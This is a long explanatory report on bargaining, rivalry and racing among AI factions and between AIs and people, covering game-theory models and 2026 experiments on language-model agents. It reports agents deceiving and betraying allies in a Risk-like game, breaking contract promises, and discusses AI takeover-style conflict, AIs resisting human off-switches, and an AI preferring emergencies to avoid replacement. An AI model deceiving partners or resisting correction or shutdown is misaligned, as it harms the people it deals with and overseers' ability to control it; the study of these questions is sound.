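Oesterheld and colleagues tested ways to give language models a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios and older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Having the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and respond to that threat in a fresh conversation worked much better. The model making the final decision then didn't know that the original threat was harmless. Further training on example responses matched the model's usual behaviour at least as closely. The experiments measured only the target's responses, so they don't show whether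 a threatener would accept the substitute.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves no side worse off than it would have been without the change, no matter how the original bargaining would have gone. The two sides can agree to such a change even if they disagree about who would have won without it.

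*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example that fits a dispute over a dam. A and B can each dare (send drones to seize the dam) or swerve (hold back). B can also concede the dam completely. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B dares | B swerves | B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

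B will never concede voluntarily, because it gets more by swerving whatever A does. If each side is confident the other will swerve, each expects to get 5 by daring. No fixed deal can give both sides 5, because the highest total available is 8. They may both dare, and then each gets −9.

They can instead agree to the following procedure before either side acts.

1. Each side secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a card, and they reveal the cards together.
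2. If at least one card says "swerve", B concedes the dam and A pays B. The payment is 3 if only A wrote "dare", 5 if only B did, and 4 if neither did.
3. If both cards say "dare", they hold a lottery. With probability 5/12 they fight, and otherwise both hold back.

The procedure gives these average payoffs.

| | B writes "dare" | B writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| A writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
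| A writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff is 2.5 plus half the original payoff, so the incentives stay the same. In both games, A should dare only if it thinks B's chance of daring is below one in six. If both sides choose as they would have without the cards, neither can do worse on average, and usually at least one does better. When both would have dared, they fight in only 5 out of 12 cases.

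The result assumes that neither side chooses an option when another would be better for it whatever the other side does, and that the sides play two games with the same incentives in the same way. This example also requires A to pay with something, such as computing hardware, that is worth as much to B as to A.

Not every game allows such an improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made improvements considerably more common in randomly generated games. Sometimes an improvement is possible only if the sides also agree to destroy part of their gains. This may be the only way to improve one side's results without changing the other side's incentives.

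In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original version, the sides send representatives and jointly agree to give them different goals. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) points out that each side would then need to inspect the other's representative closely enough to confirm its goals. With cards, each side only has to check afterwards that the other did what the cards required. A court or the risk of a bad reputation could enforce this, but the strongest factions may not be subject to any court, and B could refuse to concede after losing.

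A threatener may reject the procedure even if it trusts the enforcement. Suppose B relies on A's fear of a clash to make A swerve. B may worry that A will write "dare" more often because each side now loses 2 instead of 9 in a clash. A has no incentive to do so, but B can't be sure that A will recognize this.

### Agents that calculate their chances

Oesterheld and Conitzer designed their approach for sides that can't put probabilities on how their representatives would play. DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether sides that do estimate these probabilities, and maximise expected utility, would also want an improvement. Under the renegotiation method described earlier, these sides can safely fall back on the point where each gets its lowest payoff from any efficient deal.

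In the forest example, every efficient outcome leaves the forest standing. Among these outcomes, the worst for A is losing the station, and the worst for B is gaining nothing. Suppose B's program would burn the forest if A refused, and A's program would refuse. The two programs could instead agree that A will dismantle the station and B will leave the forest alone. A then loses 0.1 rather than 0.2, and B avoids the 0.01 it would have lost by burning the forest.

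This is safe only if each side is certain that the other's program will treat it as if it had never offered to renegotiate when the two programs can't agree on an improvement. Each side must also read the other's code exactly and recognise a program that can renegotiate, so the method needs far more transparency than the cards do.

B has another reason to hesitate. If A expects B to renegotiate, A will lose the station whether it gives in or refuses, so the threat gives A no reason to give in. B would therefore like A to believe that B will burn the forest if A refuses. If B can commit publicly before A chooses a program, B may do better by ruling out renegotiation, but then the forest will burn if A has already committed to refuse.

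## Judge whether rivalry will undo the agreement

The terms that A and B agree on reflect how strong each is when they sign. If B later becomes much stronger, it can demand better terms, and A may prefer to fight before that happens. Rivalry can also do damage without war, because each side may give up safety or other things it values to keep pace with the other.

### When power is about to shift

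Suppose the basin yields benefits worth 1 in each of two periods. Fighting a war lowers A's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes all the benefits from then on. A's chance of winning is 0.9 now, but it will fall to 0.2 by the second period because B is building a large drone fleet.

If A fights now, it expects 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7. B can offer A at most the whole basin in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, B will only have to give A what A could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. B can promise more, but A knows B will have no reason to keep the promise. A can count on at most 1.1 from peace, so it fights. Both sides would have preferred a binding deal that gave A 1.75 and B 0.25.

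If A's chance of winning falls only from 0.6 to 0.5, war now is worth 1.1 to A, while a deal can be worth up to 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so the two factions can settle.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes more generously that B, once strong, might concede anything short of the point where it would rather fight. If war would also lower B's payoff by 0.1, B could let A have 0.3 in the second period. That raises A's best deal to 1.3, still less than 1.7.

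A side that is already very strong is harder to reassure. Suppose B concedes as little as it can. If A has a 0.9 chance of winning now, it will fight if that chance is about to fall below 0.8, whereas with a 0.6 chance it will fight only if the chance is about to fall below 0.2. The stronger A already expects 0.9 of the basin from fighting in the first period, so offering it the whole basin for that period adds only 0.1. B could solve the problem by giving A a lasting source of strength now, such as defences that keep its chance of winning at 0.8 or more.

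Powell shows that an advantage from striking first works in the same way, because a side that chooses to talk gives the other a chance to strike first. Suppose a war destroys a fifth of the basin, and whichever side strikes first improves its odds, so that A would win 75% of the time by striking first and B would win 55% of the time by doing so. To hold back, A needs at least 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of the basin and B needs at least 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, which add up to 1.04, more than the whole basin.

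The thing in dispute may itself be a source of power. Fearon found that this need not cause a war if each small piece of land changes the odds of winning only slightly, because one side can keep making small concessions. A dam that controls the whole river is more dangerous because it can't be handed over in pieces. In Powell's version of the model, if war destroys a fifth of the benefits, control of the dam would have to change the odds by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

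Powell also describes how the cost of deterrence can cause war without a shift in power. Suppose A and B together spend 15% of the basin's output every year on deterring each other, while a war would permanently destroy 10% of that output and leave the winner with no one to deter. If both care enough about the future, at least one will prefer to attack. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. By reducing this cost, limits on weapons can help keep the peace even if they leave the balance of power unchanged.

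### Rapid progress in AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects large shifts of power between AIs and people. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and can help build better AI systems. A fast shift leaves the declining side little time to arm, find allies or negotiate. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop such a shift.

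When both sides are AIs, the gap in strength between them matters more than how fast they improve. If A and B double their strength together, the odds of a war may not change. But one discovery could put B ahead for a few months until A copied it, so the two sides might take turns fearing decline.

Fear of a shift in power can be enough to start a war. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning will probably stay at 0.9 but might collapse to 0.2. A can get 1.7 by fighting now. If it keeps the peace, it can get 1.8 if the odds hold, but only 1.1 if they collapse. A therefore expects to do better by fighting if it thinks the chance of a collapse is above one in seven. Goldstein points out that AI capabilities are hard to measure, so A could attack to prevent a shift that was never going to happen.

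Some bargains would change the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are bargains over whether AIs may improve themselves and whether people may keep an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since any right to improve gives the AIs more power. Two AI factions could accept equal limits on computing power, an option that people and AIs may lack. Equal limits would leave the balance of power roughly unchanged, unless one side makes much better use of its chips.

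Goldstein also worries that people and AIs would struggle to limit a war once it began. Human enemies often rely on *focal points*, obvious lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. AIs may have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return for sparing human ones. Two AI factions would find it easier to limit a war, because both have data centres and power stations, but the problem would return if only one of them included people. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing "price lists", which might match each human city to a computing cluster that the other side would lose if it attacked that city.

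To address shifts of power, he proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving AI systems. Factions could also settle their future shares by building a joint successor, if each could verify what the successor would do.

### Divided factions

So far we have treated each faction as a single actor. But Powell shows how a war can start when the group in charge of one side gains from fighting, even though the side as a whole loses.

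Suppose two groups of AI systems compete to run A. The group in charge keeps 80% of whatever A has and gives the other group 20% to prevent a revolt. The group now in charge has a 50% chance of staying in charge if there is peace and a 90% chance if A wins a war. A has a 60% chance of winning, and a war would destroy a tenth of the basin.

If A were a single actor, it would accept any share of the basin above 54%, and B would let it have up to 64%. But A's leaders expect to keep only half of A's share in peacetime, since they are as likely to end up with 80% of it as with 20%. After a victory they would keep 74% on average, so war is worth about 40% of the basin to them (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.74). They would need A to get about 80% of the basin to do as well in peace, and B would rather fight than give up that much.

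The other group in A could try to secure peace by promising to look after the leaders if they lost control, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was in charge. A's members can remove the leaders' motive for conflict by guaranteeing both groups equal shares whoever runs A. This could matter for an AI system that expects its developers to replace it unless an emergency makes it indispensable.

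Leaders who merely avoid the losses of a war are less dangerous. In the earlier example, both sides preferred a deal to war if it gave A between 50% and 70% of the basin. If A's leaders bore none of the losses, they would demand at least 60%, which was A's chance of winning. This would halve the bargaining range, but a deal would still be possible.

A faction may also be unable to control its own members. If A has 100 units that can each launch an attack, and each has a 1% chance per year of doing so without permission, there is a 63% chance of at least one unauthorized attack in a year, assuming the units fail independently. But if they are copies of one AI system, a single flaw or break-in could make them all go rogue at once. A treaty can allow for rogue units by requiring A to stop them and compensate B, and letting B retaliate if A doesn't.

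### Why rivals cut safety

Factions that never fight may still race to build better AI, and the one that takes the fewest precautions may win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
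- The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

The quantity *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The quantity μ measures how much skill matters compared with haste. When μ is large, a team gains little advantage by cutting safety.

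Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so

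*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The paper gives similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams, they give the following chances of disaster.

| Skill (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
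| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With μ = 2, *e* = 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 60%. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

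With no enmity, no team has a reason to cut safety. A team gets a payoff of 1 if any team's AI works, so it gains nothing by finishing first. If it does finish first, lower safety only makes a disaster more likely.

If B would cover the whole basin with data centres after winning, A would get nothing, just as it would in a disaster, so A's enmity is 1 even if it doesn't hate B. An agreement about what happens after the race can therefore make the race safer. If the winner gets 60% of the basin and the loser 40%, losing is worth two thirds as much as winning, so *e* falls to 1/3. With μ = 1 and public capabilities, this lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 30%. An equal split would lower it to zero. These figures assume that the loser can hold the winner to the agreement, which will be difficult if winning the race also brings military dominance.

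*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models a race over time in which two states can deploy a new technology at once or wait until they know how to use it more safely, and the one that is behind may catch up. Enmity is again the reason to cut corners on safety. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is close to the leader, the laggard takes the risk while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, by contrast, a tie is the most dangerous position. A designer who wants to make a race safer by narrowing the gap therefore has to know how hostile the rivals are and whether they are able to wait.

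Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. Suppose A and B would both decline to deploy a system with a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If engineers reduce that chance to 15%, and both therefore deploy it, the risk rises from zero to at least 15%.

People seem to behave similarly when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. Risk preferences alone did not explain their choices. The experiment involved people in a simplified game, so it is only indirect evidence about AI factions.

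### What rivals should know about each other

In most rows of the table, teams that know more about one another are in more danger. The reason is clearest when two rivals are close. Suppose A is ahead of B by Δ and chooses safety *s*. B can overtake A by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and its AI will then work with about that probability. If B lets A win instead, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). B holds back only if this is at least *s* − Δ, which means that A can keep its lead only by choosing

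*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, A's safety can be no higher than 0.2, so the chance of disaster is at least 80%. If neither side knew how close the race was, each would weigh the danger against a small gain in its average chance of winning. But information can also make the race safer. When skill and enmity are both low, public capabilities are safer than private ones (last row of the table), because a team that can see it is far ahead has no need to hurry.

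Secrecy seems to help in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each team makes one decision and can't respond to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about hidden progress in a model where rivals can respond. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, on a scale where the firms' top speed is 1. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

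A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms slow down from top speed to *g*, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). If one slows down alone, it gives up (1 − *g*)α, because its rival still advances at full speed. The firms' choices depend on how these losses compare with the risk from racing, which is represented in the model by a single rate of disaster.

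| Risk from racing, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5 | Result when the firms start level |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The firms cannot sustain a safe pace |
| From 0.5 to 1 | They may both race or both keep to a safe pace |
| Above 1 | Keeping to a safe pace is stable, and constant racing is not |

In the middle range, each firm would slow down if it expected the other to do the same. Their problem is closer to choosing which side of the river to fly on than to the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the view that the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people overestimate the rewards of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

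Hidden progress makes a safe pace harder to sustain. If a firm can develop a model in secret before releasing it, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. When the risk is in the middle range and below its upper limit, each firm would gain by racing in secret if the secret period could exceed a certain length. A treaty between A and B may therefore need to require disclosure of whether each side is keeping to the agreed speed, but as little as possible about how close the race is. For example, inspectors might report only whether a faction has exceeded its limit.

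Rivals can also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the side that is behind gives up one kind of dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because the lagging side would lose access to the discoveries if it broke its promise.

### The AI laboratories' pledges in 2026

The companies that build frontier AI faced a version of this problem in 2026. They are run by people rather than AIs, but each has reason to fear that a rival will press ahead if it slows down. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter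 urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman pledged to match this. The companies still supported slowing down as a joint step. As of 7 October 2026, neither company's commitment on evaluators set a speed limit or a penalty for breaking one. The evaluators could still be useful, because they might shorten the time in which a company can get ahead unseen.

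### Losing out by caring about other things

In a race to the bottom, each side chooses to sacrifice safety because it fears losing. Selection can produce a similar result even if nobody makes that choice. Suppose A and B start with equal resources. A reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year. B spends some of its income planting forests and grows by 9%. After a century B holds 29% of the total, and after three centuries it holds 6%. Neither side has changed its values, but A's values now determine how most of the world's resources are used.

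Robin Hanson, an economist, applied this reasoning to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). If many groups compete to settle the galaxy, the groups at the frontier will be those that put the most resources into spreading quickly, whatever their founders wanted. Dan Hendrycks made a related argument about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems vary, developers copy features of the successful ones into later systems, and some systems spread more than others. He argued that competition between companies and between armies would favour AIs that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. On this view, if A and B agree to protect forests or people, factions that keep such an agreement will shrink relative to those that don't.

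Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offers a reply in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever one group does to gain long-term influence, another group with similar resources can do too, with similar success. Influence here means resources that their owner can later use for any purpose. B could therefore copy A by reinvesting everything for a century, and then plant its forests with half the world's resources instead of 29%. If this is right, competition selects for patience rather than for any particular values, because a faction that loves forests can be as patient as one that loves paperclips.

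The reply fails if B can't postpone acting on its values. If B clears an ancient forest to make room for factories, planting new trees a century later won't bring it back. A faction that cares about people alive today must feed and protect them now, and an enemy can threaten them.

It also fails if B is unwilling or unable to copy A's strategy. A might gain ground by threatening atrocities or by running a 10% risk of destroying the basin, and B may care too much about the victims or the basin to do the same. B may also be too small for some strategies, such as building a chip industry that is profitable only at a huge scale. And B can't copy a secret method that it hasn't discovered.

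B must also still have its values when the time comes to spend. People who hand their resources to an AI system can use this strategy only if the AI shares their goals. An AI faction has a similar problem with its own successors. After a century of selecting systems for growth, B might find that its leaders no longer want forests.

Finally, waiting is worthwhile only if spending eventually becomes safe, either because the competition ends or because each side can protect what it has against a larger rival. If A is still growing and still hostile after a century, B will fall behind as soon as it starts to plant.

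### Shared law

Law is one way to provide that protection. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argued that people should care more about sharing a good system of law with robots than about sharing values with them. A and B could disagree completely about forests and still both prefer living under courts that protect property to living with a permanent risk of war.

Law makes slower growth less dangerous, though it doesn't stop some factions from growing faster than others. In the example above, B's share falls to 29% after a century, yet its resources have grown more than 5,000-fold. If A can't seize them, B can plant far more forest than it could at the start. Law can also ban the most harmful ways of competing. If every faction has to meet the same safety standard, a careful faction no longer falls behind by meeting it.

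Without a stronger authority above them, the factions have to enforce the law on each other. Suppose five equally strong factions agree to defend any member that another attacks. An attacker then faces four times its own strength. The other members have a reason to help the victim, because a faction that robs one member could later rob another. Clear legal rights can also serve as focal points, since everyone can see when a faction has violated them.

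Weaker members are safe only while the others think they could be robbed next themselves. If one faction is obviously different, for instance because it alone includes people, the others might agree to rob it without feeling any less secure. As in the earlier case of three factions, the attackers could also buy off members that might otherwise resist.

Uneven growth can eventually overwhelm the law too. If one of the five factions grows by 10% a year and the others by 9%, it will be stronger than the other four together after about 150 years. At 100% and 90% a year, this takes about 27 years. The other four would have to act while they were still stronger together, for instance by limiting the weapons that any one faction may hold, and early enough that the faster-growing faction did not see the limit as a reason to attack.

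## What happens when AI agents are given these devices

Researchers have tested language-model agents with repeated dealing, reputation, mediators and contracts, telling each agent to maximise its own score. The agents made good use of enforced contracts but used reputation poorly.

### Four devices compared

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played four games in which everyone does worse by reasoning selfishly than by cooperating.

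- *Prisoner's dilemma.* The payoffs are the same as in A and B's promise to keep weapons out of the basin.
- *Traveler's dilemma.* Two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and both receive the lower price. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower one gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less, so each wants to go just below the other.
- *Trust game.* One player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns.
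- *Public goods game.* Three players each decide whether to contribute to a common pot. A contribution takes 1 from the player who makes it and gives 0.5 to each of the three.

With repetition, an agent kept the same partner and could see the last three rounds. With reputation, it met a new partner each round and saw a record of that partner's recent conduct. In both cases, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. With mediation, each agent proposed a plan for the mediator, and with contracts, each proposed a contract. The agents voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to use the winning one. The experimenters guaranteed that the game would carry out whatever the agents accepted.

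The table shows the average results on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the results after the researchers simulated competition between the models. They did not calculate this for reputation.

| Device | Mixed population | After competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the record of past partners | 0.23 | |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | |
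| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a device, the five newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most games. Results varied between games, so the evidence that mediation works better than repetition is weaker than the evidence that both work better than no device.

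Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. Agents usually punished cheats, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with a newcomer that had no record, so a good record did not help an agent. A longer record, which also covered the conduct of past partners, made results worse, although in theory it helps agents tell whether a past defection was a breach or a punishment for one. These results give a faction little reason to expect third parties to reward its honesty.

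Agents in the reputation tests also cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. With a fixed partner, they cooperated about as much when the chance of another round was 70% as when it was 90%. This is consistent with the theory, because both are above the 50% needed to sustain cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma when players can see every breach.

Contracts worked well partly because the agents needed only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts ensured that no agent could do better by defecting, whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, and every model except Claude wrote a working contract only 50% to 67% of the time. An enforced contract can also raise the total payoff while leaving one side well behind. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if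 everyone had cooperated, because other agents paid it. Claude averaged 0.56, with a wide margin of error, and the researchers describe it as sometimes too nice to partners that defected.

### Does competition drive cooperation out?

To simulate competition, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal numbers of each model. In each of 1,000 steps, models that scored above average became more common and the others became rarer. Without a device, the more cooperative models disappeared and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose to at least 0.99.

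It rose because the models that used the devices poorly became rarer. GPT-4o, for example, scored only 0.24 under mediation. It sometimes recognised that delegating to the mediator was its best choice, but then acted at random to stay unpredictable. As GPT-4o became rarer, the remaining models more often met partners that used the mediator well.

Hanson and Hendrycks argued that competition favours whoever sacrifices everything else to grow or gain power. These results show that competition doesn't have to eliminate cooperation, because selection favours whatever earns the most, and with a working device that can be keeping promises. But competition did drive out cooperation in the tests without a device, so the argument still applies wherever factions lack a working device.

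The simulation also gave the models no way to attack the device, such as by bribing the mediator or hiding income from a contract. Real factions might gain the most by taking control of the enforcer. Selection could only choose among six existing models, so no new strategy could emerge. The agents cooperated mainly because it raised their own scores, and competition did not make them care about anyone else. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same devices could help agents collude against outsiders.

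### Promises in words and in code

In Tewolde and colleagues' contract tests, the agents agreed on payments for simple choices. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder task, in which one side often has to help first and rely on the other to return the favour later. Two agents cross a board of 16 squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, so each may need the other's help. An agent scores 20 points for reaching the far corner, plus 5 for each chip it has left, and gets nothing if it doesn't arrive. The researchers tested six models on 80 boards, with each model playing against a copy of itself.

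An agent could promise to pay the chips for some of its partner's later moves, but nothing forced it to keep the promise. On average, agents broke 32% of these promises when they came due, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. These figures include cases where an agent had run out of the right chips, so they combine betrayal with bad planning, both of which left the partner stranded.

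In other games, the agents could first negotiate a binding contract about who would pay for which squares. In one version, another language model turned the agreed terms into structured data that the game could enforce. Once both agents approved it, the game transferred the chips automatically, and an agent that couldn't pay scored zero. In a second version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model read the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the contract covered the move.

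Coded contracts raised the average joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither agent could finish without the other, they also made it more likely that both would finish, while natural-language contracts made it less likely.

| Contract | Both agents finished |
|---|---|
| Coded | 79% |
| None | 61% |
| Natural language | 46% |

The natural-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, roughly 2.6 per game. The two agents needed help with four squares in total, so under either kind of contract they usually had to make further deals during the game. They proposed an average of 3.0 such deals per game with coded contracts and 1.4 with natural-language ones. When agents turned down a deal, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% of the time under coded ones. They seem to have assumed that the looser,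 natural-language contracts covered more than they did. Factions that rely on broad statements of values risk the same mistake, because such statements can leave each side believing it has a guarantee that the other never gave.

### When one side can manage alone

On 40 of the boards, the red agent could finish without help but the blue agent couldn't. Coded contracts raised the blue agent's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the red agent's. Without contracts, no model on these boards reached a deal that left both agents better off than going alone.

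The red agent could score up to 70 alone, and the best possible joint score was 140. Bargaining theory predicts that the red agent would claim a good part of the difference, because it can walk away and the blue agent can't. But in 49% of the coded contracts on these boards, each side agreed to pay for the same number of squares. The models seem to have split the squares evenly and ignored what each side could get without a deal. A strong faction would have little reason to keep using an agent that negotiated like this.

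The form of the contract also affected the terms. Wyse and colleagues tried a third version, in which the agents traded points for finishing instead of paying for each other's squares. On the boards where the red agent was stronger, 39% of these contracts gave points to only one side. When the red agent made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it received an average of 7.4 points more than it had to pay. A weaker faction might therefore get better terms by negotiating over specific actions than over a single sum.

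Wyse and colleagues ran each board only once per model and contract type, except with GPT-4.1, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one model.

### Agents with opposed roles

The agents described so far were only trying to score points. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) gave agents conflicting principles. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of opposed roles, such as minimising cost and maximising quality. They assigned the roles to two copies of Qwen3-14B, which discussed moral and practical dilemmas for up to seven turns. Another model judged whether the two had agreed on a concrete plan and scored the plan. Training then increased the likelihood of the kinds of dialogue that led to high scores.

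During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent wants to protect the client's confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed that the therapist encourage the client to come forward voluntarily, a plan similar to the hybrid goods described earlier.

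These agents were much less opposed than factions might be. They were instructed to serve a shared ideal and take each other's aims into account, and they scored zero if they didn't agree, so even a bad deal was better than none. Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not measure how far each plan met either side's aims, and they acknowledge that faster agreement may mean one side gave in too early.

They also trained a version of the model to serve the same ideal without any negotiation. Judges preferred its solutions to conflicts over the original model's only about 40% of the time. Teaching an AI good values may therefore not teach it to settle a dispute with someone who has different ones.

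### Alliances in a game with one winner

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, studied agents whose aims clash. Four players fight over 12 territories, as in the board game Risk. Each has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions, and the first to succeed wins. Players can see only the territories they own or border. They can negotiate in private, promise not to attack and send each other troops, but nothing enforces their deals. The researchers ran more than 1,100 games with six models, including 82 in which a person played against three AI agents.

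Agents did better when they could make deals, even though nothing enforced those deals. An agent with ordinary instructions won 22.2% of its games, but only 12.3% when it could not negotiate. In ordinary play, agents kept about 70% of their agreements. Their private reasoning showed that they sent deceptive messages in about a fifth of their negotiations. In one game, an agent hid its real goal from one ally, persuaded that ally to attack another, and later betrayed the first ally to win.

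Instructions to bargain harder or to deceive made agents more successful.

| Instructions | Games won |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.2% |
| Propose deals that favour yourself | 30.9% |
| Seek more support from opponents | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

The instruction to deceive raised the share of negotiations with a deceptive message from 21% to 83%, but lowered the share of agreements the agent kept only from 71% to 62%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, deceived more often than the average agent but kept more of its agreements than the human players did. An agent's record of keeping promises may therefore not show how often it lies about its plans. A treaty could require proof of the facts it relies on, as well as punish breaches.

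The people kept 65% of their agreements, which was not significantly different from the average AI agent's rate. They won about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro and almost twice as often as the average agent, while promising opponents far less military support.

Only one player can win the game, so every alliance must end and no division of the map could satisfy two players at once, whereas A and B could share the basin indefinitely. The results are more relevant to three or more factions that are competing for total control and can change allies.

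### Unfamiliar partners

AI agents also have trouble cooperating with partners they have never met. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams designed agents for social situations they had not seen in advance. In one, the elders of two villages had to negotiate an alliance against raiders and keep the support of their own villagers. In another, workers had to decide whether to strike.

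On a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), the agents averaged 0.43. Only five clearly did better than a simple agent designed to act rationally. The agents did worse in situations that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at the last of these, which boycotts and mutual defence pacts depend on. All the teams had to build on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, so current models might do much better.

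*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and AI agents trade. Players in groups of three started with equal numbers of coloured chips and took turns proposing swaps. Each player had its own secret values for most of the colours. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o achieved 62%. A conventional program, written for this game to estimate the other players' values from their responses, achieved 74% to 80% across all versions.

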